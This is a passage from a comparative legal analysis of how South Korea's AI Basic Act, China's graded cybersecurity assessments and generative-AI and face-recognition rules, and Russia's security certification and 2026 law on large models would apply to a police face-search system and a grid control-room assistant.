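A police force that develops its own software might have no duties. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a similar gap for banks at a seminar in November 2026. Kang said a bank that assesses loans with its own AI could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so is not an operator. Kang did not say this argument was correct, but wanted the law to rule it out.

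### Asking the ministry for confirmation

Before supplying a system, an operator must review whether it is high-impact. If the operator is unsure, Article 33 lets it ask the minister to confirm the system's status, which it does in four steps:

1. It compares the system with the listed areas and judges how significant the impact would be.
2. It writes down its conclusion and reasons. The lawyer's guide recommends this even when the answer is no, because otherwise the operator cannot prove that it did the review.
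3. It applies online, attaching an overview of the product and an outline of the training data.
4. The minister, who may consult an expert committee, confirms whether the system is high-impact.

The ministry can take a long time to reply and can extend its deadline, so companies have to allow for this before a launch. A free support desk gives advice but does not decide a system's status.

Confirmation settles only which rules apply, so an operator that receives a "no" has not shown that its product is safe.

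### The operator's duties

Article 34 lists five main duties for operators that supply high-impact AI:

1. **Risk management.** The operator makes a plan, assigns people to carry it out, and identifies, analyses and deals with the risks.
2. **Explanation.** As far as is technically feasible, it prepares to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data. Under the ministry's guideline, the developer prepares this material and the company that supplies the service explains it.
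3. **User protection.** This covers data management, testing before release, monitoring in use and feedback from users.
4. **Human oversight.** The operator decides when and how people can intervene, trains them and inspects the system regularly. It also publishes contact details for those in charge.
5. **Records.** It keeps documents that show what it did under the other four headings.

The minister publishes detailed measures and may recommend that operators follow them. Operators that have taken equivalent measures count as having complied. The decree also exempts operators of nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of these duties if they comply with the laws for their sectors.

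Operators have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the duties. The ministry's guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, includes a document template and a self-check list, but its completed example is about hiring. Park points out that the measures are broad procedures, not adapted to particular uses. He argues that a system that affects safety needs explanations based on test methods, safety standards and incident logs, while one that affects rights needs explanations of how it reached a decision. A general template could easily lead a grid vendor to describe its algorithm at length and say little about its worst forecast.

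Under Article 35, operators must also "endeavor" to assess a product's effect on people's fundamental rights before they supply it, with attention to vulnerable groups. The ministry's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026) divides the work into preparation, assessment and follow-up, and provides a form with a worked example. This duty is the only part of the high-impact rules that directly concerns people like a wrongly matched suspect, but an operator that skips the assessment faces neither an order nor a fine. The duty falls on the supplier, who may not know how large the police database is or how many innocent people officers will question.

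### Voluntary certification and public purchasing

Article 30 allows the ministry to support private organisations that verify or certify the safety and trustworthiness of AI on a voluntary basis, according to the translation by KLRI (2026), a government legal research institute. Suppliers should try to obtain a certificate before selling high-impact AI, but they can sell it without one. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body that worked on the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, has offered a voluntary certificate since 2023.

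Under Article 35, public buyers must give "priority consideration" to high-impact products that have been certified or have undergone an impact assessment. This could give vendors of both example systems a strong incentive to pay for an assessment that the law does not require, because South Korea's police and the bodies that run its high-voltage grid are public. However, the article does not specify how much weight the preference has, so a police force could consider the assessed product first and still buy a cheaper one.

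An amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 added a preference for AI products in general. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft decree, under which a product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI. The TTA was to help with the technical review, according to The Asia Business Daily. The confirmation does not show that the product is accurate or safe.

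The new preference for AI makes no difference when a police force compares three face-search systems, because all three use AI. An impact assessment can still set one apart. But a grid operator comparing an AI assistant with a conventional forecasting program has to consider the AI assistant first, whether or not anyone has assessed it. American and allied security agencies, however, advise operators to ask first whether they need AI.

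The Act also protects officials from liability if a public body loses money by buying or using AI, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This may encourage cautious officials to try useful products, but it gives them less reason to insist on test results.

### The first year

The ministry can order an operator to correct a violation or suspend the activity, and administrative fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The EU's maximum for breaches of its high-risk rules is €15 million or more. For a large vendor, a suspension would be far more serious than the fine.

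Companies had asked for a delay, but a bill to postpone the Act by three years failed in committee. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the obligations but promised flexible enforcement. For at least the first year, the ministry will not impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The duties have applied since January 2026.

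*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content, and 117 (25%) were about whether a system was high-impact. The enquiries show that some companies take the first step seriously. But they were requests for advice, so they do not show how many companies requested formal confirmation or obtained a certificate, or whether any product became safer.

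The National Information Society Agency, which wrote the guideline on which systems are high-impact, has eight employees handling high-impact AI. In October, parliament learned that all eight also had other duties (최, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*). The agency planned for them to spend about 30% of their time on high-impact AI, which would equal two or three full-time employees for the whole country. The agency's head said he would consider hiring more.

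The planned budget for 2027 has a similar imbalance, with 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The safety budget is less than 0.5% of the larger sum. The ministry promised a safety plan for December.

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, partly to protect infrastructure. Another would require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI and to control who can access the system. This would give the police their own duties under the Act for the first time.

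### Objections from both sides

Industry complains mainly about uncertainty. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of the businesses that use their systems. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, and that the Act confuses "high impact" with "high risk". A system can have a large impact on people and still rarely go wrong. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants binding law to set the test for a significant impact, so that companies can predict its result.

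Civil-society groups think the Act does too little. A report on the APC (2025) website criticizes the lack of banned uses, the narrow high-impact category, the low penalties, the few remedies for people harmed and the security exemption. The ministry narrowed the high-impact category further after the Act passed.

These complaints are partly compatible. A binding rule that named police face searches and control-room assistants, and gave separate duties to their vendors and users, would be clearer and stricter. The critics disagree mainly about how many systems should be covered. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, who also spoke at the November seminar, considers the Act's provisions on compensation inadequate, but wants the government to study the costs and benefits of any new rule before adding it.

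### The face search and the grid assistant

The police face search falls under biometric analysis for criminal investigations. Its vendor might argue that the impact is not significant because an officer checks every match. The guideline also covers only certain biometric uses, so the vendor would be wise to ask for confirmation. If the system is high-impact, the vendor must carry out the five duties and should try to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The vendor must test the software but decides what counts as a pass. This Act does not require the police to get a judge's approval or to tell a suspect that software picked them out.

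The grid assistant also falls in a listed area, but the high-impact duties probably don't apply to it because a human operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Its vendor must still carry out the initial review and should record how often operators reject its advice, as evidence that a human really decides. If the vendor offers a version that opens and closes the breakers itself, the vendor must review its status again. That version would be much closer to the fully automated supply that the guideline covers.

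## China's graded security assessments

Chinese cybersecurity law puts its duties on whoever runs a network, including state bodies, whereas South Korea's AI law puts them on suppliers. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, operators grade each network or information system from one to five. They file those graded two or higher with the police and have those graded three or higher tested every year. The scheme is older than most of today's AI, and its tests cover how well a system resists attack rather than how accurate its answers are.

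Separate rules cover critical infrastructure, generative AI services for the public and face recognition.

### How a system gets its grade

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law makes the scheme compulsory. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the five grades in a note. The grade depends on what a successful attack would harm, and how badly:

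| What the attack harms | Some harm | Severe harm | Exceptionally severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of individuals and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A police face search would probably belong in grade three, because thieves who copied a city's police photographs could do severe harm to social order. The grade does not depend on how often the search names the wrong person. When grading the grid assistant, the operator likewise considers what an attacker could do through the control-room network, but not what a bad forecast could do without an attack.

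The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, described the procedure in guidance translated as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020):

1. The operator lists its networks and grades each one. It grades a new network while still planning it.
2. From grade two, it files the network with the police and with the authority for its sector. The police check the grade and the documents, then issue a filing certificate.
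3. From grade three, it hires an approved assessor every year and sends both authorities the report. A new network must go through this assessment before it enters service.
4. The operator repairs the weaknesses that the assessor finds.

Operators of grade-three networks must also have their use of encryption assessed at the same time.

### What the assessor checks and how the score works

Assessors follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019), and a companion standard that lists the required protections. The assessment resembles the security audit described earlier but gives more attention to buildings and paperwork. A tender from the committee that manages Beijing's main railway station areas lists the checks for a grade-two system under ten headings, five technical and five organisational.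 A 2025 contract for testing Beijing's city-enforcement data platform applies the same standards at grade three, where the requirements are stricter.

| Heading | Examples of what the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Physical environment | Locks, fire protection and power supply in the server room |
| Communications network | Separation of network zones, protection of data in transit |
| Network boundary | Outside connections, detection of intruders |
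| Computing environment | Logins, access rights, known flaws, backups, personal data |
| Management centre | Control of administrators and their logs |
| Policies, organisation, staff, construction and operation (five headings) | Departing employees, outsourced software, changes, emergency plans |

The ministry changed the scoring in 2025. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), explains that a system now counts as compliant only if it scores over 90% and has no major risk. A system that scores 96% but lets outsiders log in with a default password would therefore fail, while one that scores 91% with many small gaps could pass. This is a sensible improvement on an average, which can hide a single serious flaw.

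The ministry also told operators to update their filings between March and November 2025 for all systems at grade two or above, and to add a questionnaire on their data and its flows across borders. Operators of systems at grade three or above must submit a protection plan every year.

A poor result can have commercial consequences because, according to Yin and colleagues, an organisation without the certification can lose access to public contracts and to licences in sectors such as energy. The 2020 guidance requires a new grade-three network to undergo an assessment before it enters service, but the passage containing this rule does not explicitly require the network to reach the compliant score.

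### Where AI enters the assessment

The scheme mostly treats AI models like other software. The 2019 basic standard adds requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems, but not for AI. It is unclear whether the ministry has since issued an AI extension. Its 2020 guidance recommends AI as a tool for defending networks, but does not list it among the new technologies that operators should look for when they grade their systems.

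The Beijing tender, for example, is for a project covering 647 cameras at seven railway stations. Its software detects crowds, smoke and illegal behaviour, and can search for particular pedestrians and vehicles. The committee placed the system in grade two. The tender describes dozens of security checks, including the server room's protection against lightning, but none measures how often the software picks out the wrong pedestrian.

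The committee also ordered a software test that included functional tests, a source code review and a penetration test. Testers compare the product with the contract and design documents, so they would measure recognition errors only if those documents specified an error rate. The tender itself does not specify one.

Some of the ordinary checks are still useful for AI. An assessor can ask who approved a new version of the face-search model under change management, and can check whether anyone would notice if an intruder replaced the model file under data integrity. Neither check would measure the new version's errors, and the American grid standard on software changes has the same limit.

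### The assessors and their customers

The operator chooses and pays the assessor. According to the ministry's guidance, local police must supervise assessors and check the backgrounds of their staff, so that assessments are objective, fair and secure. Assessors need a service certificate, and their testers need personal certificates.

Under the Beijing tender, the winning assessor must find the gaps, propose fixes, confirm the results and help the committee pass the assessment. The assessor therefore acts partly as a consultant, and the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid combining the two roles.

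Northern Laboratory (2026), an assessor in Shenyang that applied to list its shares, gave rare details of the assessment business when it answered questions from the Beijing Stock Exchange. It earns most of its revenue from government departments, public institutions and state-owned companies. Its 2023 accounts include a contract worth 2.62 million yuan (about $385,000) to test the systems of a police bureau in Liaoning province. In the first half of 2025, it booked another 1.22 million yuan for maintaining the same bureau's systems and running its cybersecurity, so any new test of the bureau by the company would cover its own work.

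The rules forbid assessors to subcontract tests, and those that do can be suspended. Northern Laboratory used outside help in 45 of its 737 grading projects in 2024, and says this covered only preparation, such as mapping networks and listing equipment. But in the police contract, 66% of the cost went to a China Mobile subsidiary that had no assessor's licence. The company says its own certified staff did the testing, but a server that the subcontractor leaves off the equipment list may go untested.

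These details come from one company's answers, and other assessors may work differently. They are still better evidence than outsiders usually get, because assessment reports go to the client and the authorities, and the Beijing tender requires the assessor to keep its results secret.

### Police as supervisor and user

The police run the grading scheme, supervise the assessors and use many of the systems the scheme covers. For most operators, the yearly report goes to two separate authorities, the police and the sector's regulator. When the operator is a police force, both are presumably part of the police.

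Officials present the ministry's role as part of a joint effort. Under the 2020 guidance, the police supervise, sector authorities oversee their own industries, and operators carry the main responsibility for protection. Police supervision has practical advantages, because the police know from investigating computer crime how attackers get in, and they can inspect confidential systems that a commercial regulator might not be allowed to see. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law also bars departments from using information obtained through this work for anything except cybersecurity.

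Scholars have written more about how the scheme fits with other laws than about this conflict of interest. DigiChina's *Translation*, a commentary on China's cybersecurity authorities, describes the scheme as a compliance regime that the ministry was already running about a decade before the Cybersecurity Law, with tougher standards for sensitive government and military networks. State bodies are therefore not exempt, but the scheme lacks an outside body, like the Netherlands' Court of Audit, that could tell a police force that its grade is too low or its assessor too friendly.

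The ministry's role may grow under draft rules that would extend police inspections to data security, personal information and recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *China proposes broader police cybersecurity checks in draft revamp* (2025). The algorithms covered would be those that choose what people see online, which are very different from face search systems.

### Critical infrastructure and the amended law

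Operators of critical information infrastructure have duties beyond those in the grading scheme. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law defines this infrastructure as systems in fields such as energy, transport and water whose failure could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The authority for each sector identifies these systems and reports the list to the Ministry of Public Security.

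Under Article 40, the operator must test the security of its networks at least once a year, either itself or through a hired firm, and send the results and planned improvements to its sector's authority. Self-testing does not exempt a grade-three network from its yearly assessment by an approved body. Cyberspace officials can also make spot checks.

Operators must back up important systems, vet key staff and rehearse emergencies. They must report a cybersecurity incident to the police and their sector's authority within an hour, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. As in the United States, a bad load forecast alone would be unlikely to count as a cybersecurity incident.

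The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, the first change since the law came into force in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and supervision. Jin Xin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展*, quotes the law professor Zhao Peng, who thinks the change reflects a balance between development and security. The article is addressed to the state and does not require a grid company or a police force to test anything.

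The new fines matter more to operators. The maximum for infrastructure operators rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), according to Fang Yu's commentary for the news site Huanqiu. The top range applies when an operator neglects its security duties and the infrastructure loses its main functions. An operator that only skips the yearly test faces a warning and perhaps a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, which may well be less than the test costs.

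### Review of purchases

Article 37 requires an infrastructure operator to go through a national security review if it buys network products or services that may affect national security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, organises the review with other departments. In May 2023, the CAC announced that products from the US chipmaker Micron had failed a review, and infrastructure operators had to stop buying them.

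An operator that uses a product without the required review, or after it has failed one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. For a grid assistant that cost 20 million yuan, the fine would be 20 to 200 million yuan. The fine for using an unreviewed product can therefore be far larger than the fine for neglecting security and causing a grid outage.

The review examines threats to national security, such as foreign control over a product or its supply, so a domestic vendor is unlikely to fail it because of a poor forecasting model.

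### The test for public generative AI

China has an AI test with numerical pass marks, but it applies to services such as chatbots. Its legal basis is the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the test as a supporting document for the measures. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the cyberspace authorities.

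The final test is in standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services.

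The provider prepares banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The assessor then draws samples:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
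| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | All data of each type, such as text | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% and 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests are well designed, because a model that refused everything would pass one and fail the other. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot simply block those subjects.

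A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still meet the 90% mark, even if all the bad answers concern the same risk. The question bank needs only 20 questions on grossly inaccurate content, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 could contain only about ten of them. A model could get all ten wrong and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable. The standard's only other requirement on accuracy is that the provider have technical measures to improve it.

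The standard's drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, though a provider that needs a filing has a strong reason to follow it. CSET's translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) adds that the standards body has become less transparent.

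State bodies' internal systems fall outside the test. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", and the Interim Measures also exclude organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. A police force that builds a language model for its detectives does not need to test it against the question banks, but a force that offers citizens a chatbot probably does.

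Under one clause, which touches on both example systems, a provider whose public service is used for critical infrastructure or public security must have protective measures that suit the risk. The assessor checks that the provider's technical plans include such measures, but the standard does not prescribe a test of how well they work.

### Face recognition and the police

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued rules on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. CSET translated them as *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). The rules apply to anyone who uses the technology to process facial information in mainland China, except for research or for training algorithms. According to datenschutz notizen's *China's Face Recognition Regulation*, they cover any organisation or individual.

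The measures contain no exemption for the police, so as written they also bind police forces. However, other laws take precedence over several of the duties. Users of face recognition must inform people beforehand unless a law provides otherwise, and China's Personal Information Protection Law lets state bodies withhold this notice when giving it would obstruct their work. The consent rules apply only to users who rely on consent, which a detective searching for a suspect does not.

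Other duties have no such exception. Before using a face search, the police must assess its effect on people's rights, the risk of leaks and the quality of the safeguards, and keep the report for at least three years. Once a system stores the faces of 100,000 people, its user must file it within 30 working days with the provincial cyberspace authority or a higher one, and attach the assessment. A body outside the police therefore at least receives a document about a police system. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs.

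The measures do not require the assessment to include a false positive identification rate, and they do not set a match threshold or require a judge's approval for a search. The police ministry and the CAC share the job of inspecting users. There is little public evidence that either has inspected a police force under these rules, or that police forces have filed their databases.

### What the two systems must pass

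The entries in the table apply if a city police force buys the face search and a provincial grid company installs the assistant in its main control room.

| Requirement | Police face search | Grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Probably three | Probably three or higher, as part of the control-room network |
| Yearly test by an approved assessor | Yes, for security | Yes, for security |
| Encryption assessment | Yes | Yes |
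| Extra infrastructure duties | Only if the authorities list the system | Almost certainly |
| National security review of the purchase | Only if listed, and if it may affect national security | If it may affect national security |
| Impact assessment and filing for face data | Yes, with filing from 100,000 faces | No |
| Generative AI test | No | No, if only staff use it |
| Maximum error rate in these rules | None | None |

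The grid company would also have to control how the vendor accesses the assistant. The 2020 guidance allows maintenance over the internet only when truly necessary, and requires the operator to explain its assessment and take precautions. A vendor that wants to retrain the model remotely every month would have to meet those requirements. The assessor could then check who logged in, what they changed and whether the company approved it.

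## Russia's security certification and domestic-model rules

Russia, like China with its graded assessments, mainly checks whether outsiders can break into a system. It also certifies individual security products, and since March 2026 it has tightened its rules on where software comes from. A law on large AI models, signed in July 2026, adds a check on whether a model conforms to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

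### Certificates for security products

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies protection that does not involve encryption, such as access control and intrusion detection, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) certifies encryption, according to a presentation by the consultancy ЦИБИТ (2025).

To get a firewall certified, for example, a manufacturer applies to FSTEC. An accredited laboratory tests the product, a certification body reviews the results, and FSTEC issues or refuses the certificate. The laboratory checks that the protective functions work and looks for vulnerabilities and "undeclared capabilities", which are functions missing from the documentation, such as a hidden account for the maker. The FSB certifies encryption products under its own system and grades them by the strength of the attacker they can resist.

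State information systems must use certified products. www1.ru's *Russian Government Services Obligated to Report Cyber Incidents to FSB* (2025) reports that the FSB extended its encryption rules to other systems of state enterprises and institutions in March 2025. According to CNews's *В России ужесточились требования к криптозащите госсистем* (2026), the rules now also cover outside cloud services that state systems run on. However, FSTEC's rules have let operators of critical infrastructure rely on other tests of a security product unless a law requires a certificate.

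Neither example system is a security product, so neither would normally need a certificate.

### State systems under Order 117

FSTEC's Order 117, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sets the protection requirements for state information systems and for other systems of state bodies, state unitary enterprises and state institutions (ibtrans.ru, 2026). The FSB's encryption order of March 2025 is also numbered 117. Under FSTEC's order, each organisation must write its own protection policies, standards and procedures (ibtrans.ru, *Application of new requirements for information protection in state information systems*, 2026).

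The order also requires organisations using AI to protect training data, models and their parameters from tampering, and forbids them to pass restricted information to a model's developer. They must decide which subjects or templates users may use in their queries, and check the answers against a permitted format. They must also have statistical criteria for recognising unreliable answers, and limit the decisions based on such answers.

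That last duty comes closer to a performance test than anything in China's grading scheme. A police force could set criteria that reject face matches below a certain score. But each organisation sets its own criteria, so a force could choose a very low score and still meet the duty.

In December 2025, FSTEC added AI-related risks to its database of security threats, including risks to models and training data and changes to an AI agent's instructions (www1.ru, 2025). An August 2026 draft order would require state bodies to keep AI models in a separate part of the network, use multi-factor login and filter queries starting on 1 March 2027, according to ComNews's *ФСТЭК ужесточит требования к защите ИИ в госинформационных системах* (2026).

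Russia's main grid companies are joint-stock companies, so Order 117 would not normally apply to the control-room assistant. The rules for critical infrastructure would.

### Registers of infrastructure software

Federal Law 325-FZ also took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires software used in critical infrastructure to be in one of two state registers, one for Russian software in general and the other for programs that Russian companies develop for their own use (Maximenko and Polevaya, lawyers at the firm KKMP, *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта, применяемым на объектах КИИ и ЗОКИИ*, 2026).

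A program can enter the second register only if the general register of Russian software contains nothing with similar functions. A grid company that develops its own forecasting assistant might therefore be unable to register it if a vendor has already listed a similar program in the general register, even if the company's assistant produced better forecasts.

"Significant" facilities, where a failure would do more damage, have stricter rules. In purchases for these facilities, the highest priority goes to software in a third register, for "trusted" programs. To enter it, a developer must meet these conditions, among others:

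- It controls updates from within Russia and installs them only with the user's consent.
- It can build and test the program in Russia, in isolation from foreign servers.
- It pays no foreigners for rights to the program or for work on it.
- It repairs vulnerabilities within 30 days of their publication in FSTEC's database.
- It holds a certificate for any security functions in the program.
- An accredited testing centre confirms that the program meets the requirements.

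Operators of significant facilities must also switch to trusted combinations of hardware and software by 1 January 2030. The 30-day rule is useful for any control room, whichever country the program comes from. However, none of these conditions limits the errors in a program's output.

### Trusted models in the March draft

On 18 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law that would have required state information systems to use only AI models from a register of trusted models. The same rule would have applied to significant infrastructure facilities that belonged to state bodies, institutions or enterprises. The government could have extended it to other facilities if the ministry for that sector proposed it.

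Maximenko and Polevaya list three criteria for the register. FSTEC and the FSB would have to confirm that the model is secure, including that it has no vulnerabilities or undeclared capabilities and resists outside interference. The model would also have to process data only in Russia and meet quality requirements that the authorities set for each sector.

The quality criterion was the most promising part of the draft. The energy ministry, for example, could have limited how far a system may underestimate electricity demand on very hot days. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes a certification process for quality, under procedures that the government would define. The draft contained no quality measures or pass marks.

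In *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*, Pashchenko (2026), a law lecturer at Kuban State University, criticised this gap. He found that the draft endorsed a risk-based approach but had no risk levels, and that it left the criteria for trust, the assessment procedures and the safety requirements to later rules. He acknowledged that delegation makes technical rules easier to update, but considered these matters too central to leave out of the law.

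### The law of July 2026

The government rewrote the draft before sending it to parliament. The State Duma, the lower house, passed the new 13-article text on 8 July, and the president signed it later that month as Federal Law 243-FZ. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the rewrite removed the category of trusted models, a ban on cross-border AI and the rules on liability. A presidential council on civil legislation had objected that parts of the original draft contradicted the Civil Code.

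The law covers only large foundation models, which have at least a billion parameters, perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo points out that specialised machine learning and computer vision are outside its scope. A typical face-search system and a conventional load forecaster are therefore exempt, but a grid assistant built on a large language model could be affected.

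The law defines two kinds of Russian model. The table compares them with the trusted models of the March draft.

| | Trusted model (March draft) | Sovereign model (law) | National model (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not among the three criteria | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control |
| Foreign components | Not among the three criteria | None | Allowed under an open-source licence |
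| Data | Processed in Russia | Processed and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same as for sovereign models |
| Values check | Not among the three criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Sector quality requirements | Yes | No | No |

Russian control means holding more than half the votes in the company. The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce the model's entire development, including training. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) classifies the bank Sber's model as sovereign and the internet company Yandex's as national.

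From 1 March 2027, the government may decide where only domestic models are allowed. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that systems already containing a large model on that date have until 1 September 2032 to switch, if they process and store their data in Russia. A grid company could therefore install an assistant based on a foreign open model in February 2027 and keep it for five and a half years.

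Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, write operating rules and keep documentation detailed enough for a safety assessment. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that these duties do not apply to developers of other large models. The law provides for liability but does not yet set penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

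### What happened to "trusted", and the draft decrees

Trusted software is still a legal category under Law 325-FZ, but trusted AI models are not. The category of trusted models could return, since on 17 July the law firm Firm.One still listed the March draft among the federal laws in preparation (*Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ*, 2026). However, other lawyers treat the draft as an earlier version of the law that passed, so its revival is far from certain.

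The ministry published draft decrees under the new law for consultation in late November 2026. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes how a developer would obtain sovereign or national status:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences checks the model against Russian law and the "cultural context".
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents.
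3. The security agencies must approve the application.
4. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters successful models in a public register.

The ministry calls the institute an independent testing laboratory. It is independent of the developers but belongs to a state academy. The institute develops tools for finding flaws in software, so it could probably measure a model's robustness if the government asked. The published outline does not mention such a test or specify what the security agencies will examine.

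The most important decree would set where Russian models are required. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, wants to require them in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions, but the government had not decided by 26 November, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to register in spring 2027.

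### The grid assistant and the three checks

If the assistant uses a large language model and the government allows only Russian models in control rooms, the checks cover security, origin and values.

Security directly affects safety because an attacker who changes the assistant's inputs could cause a blackout. FSTEC's methods might find the weakness beforehand. A test of resistance to outside interference could overlap with a robustness test if the laboratory manipulated sensor readings and measured the forecast error. But a security test does not normally cover errors that occur without an attacker.

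A model's origin matters less directly. A foreign supplier might stop sending updates because of sanctions, or its government might order it to tamper with the product, and a grid operator can reasonably want protection against both. Security tests are also a poor substitute for knowing who trained a model, since some flaws in a model's weights may be impossible to detect. This argument supports sovereign models more than national ones, because a national model may contain a foreign open model and any flaws in it.

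A Russian model can also perform worse than a foreign one. The grid in the earlier example has a peak load of 30,000 megawatts and a reserve of 1,500. If an assistant based on a foreign open model under-forecasts the peak by at most 4%, the shortfall is at most 1,200 megawatts, which the reserve covers. If the Russian alternative under-forecasts it by 6%, the shortfall is 1,800 megawatts, 300 more than the reserve. These figures are invented, but a rule based only on origin would require the Russian assistant even if its larger error were known.

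The values check has almost no bearing on whether the assistant works safely. It might affect how a chatbot answers questions about history or the family, but not whether a switching recommendation overloads a power line.

The checks therefore do not cover how well the assistant performs. The March draft's quality criterion could have addressed this, at least for the facilities it covered, but the law has no equivalent. A grid company can still run its own tests, and other rules for the power industry make it responsible for reliable service.

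### Police face recognition

The law on large models also leaves policing, public safety and counterterrorism to separate federal laws or presidential acts. Blavatnik School of Government's *Russia* (2026) reports that about a third of the country's one million surveillance cameras have face recognition. Moscow's "Safe City" programme uses FindFace, from the Russian company NtechLab. The Moscow metro has a separate system called Sfera, which the authorities have used to detain people, including journalists.

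According to research cited by the Blavatnik School of Government, AI video surveillance has helped solve 70% of Moscow's criminal cases. That figure does not show how many people the police stopped because of a false match. In a 2023 ruling in a case against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights called Moscow's live face recognition highly intrusive.

A Russian police force that bought the face search from the example would have to protect the photographs under FSTEC's Order 117 and encrypt them with FSB-certified products. These rules make the database harder to steal, but they do not set a maximum false positive identification rate. NtechLab's Russian origin does not make its matches more accurate either.

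### Sovereignty and the objections

The government presents the law as serving both national independence and safety. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes the explanatory note, which lists faster AI development, technological independence and the protection of individuals, society and the state as aims. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields. Shadaev also argues that Russian developers need customers and revenue before they can improve their models.

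Large companies object that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones. The objection is strong for infrastructure, where much of the harm from a worse product falls on the public. A company can also run an open model on its own servers, which removes the risk that a foreign supplier will cut off access, though not the risk of a hidden flaw.

Pashchenko doubts that Russia can achieve full technological sovereignty while its models lag behind foreign ones. He also complained that the March draft did not explain the difference between sovereign and national models. The final law explains it but leaves many of the important rules to decrees.

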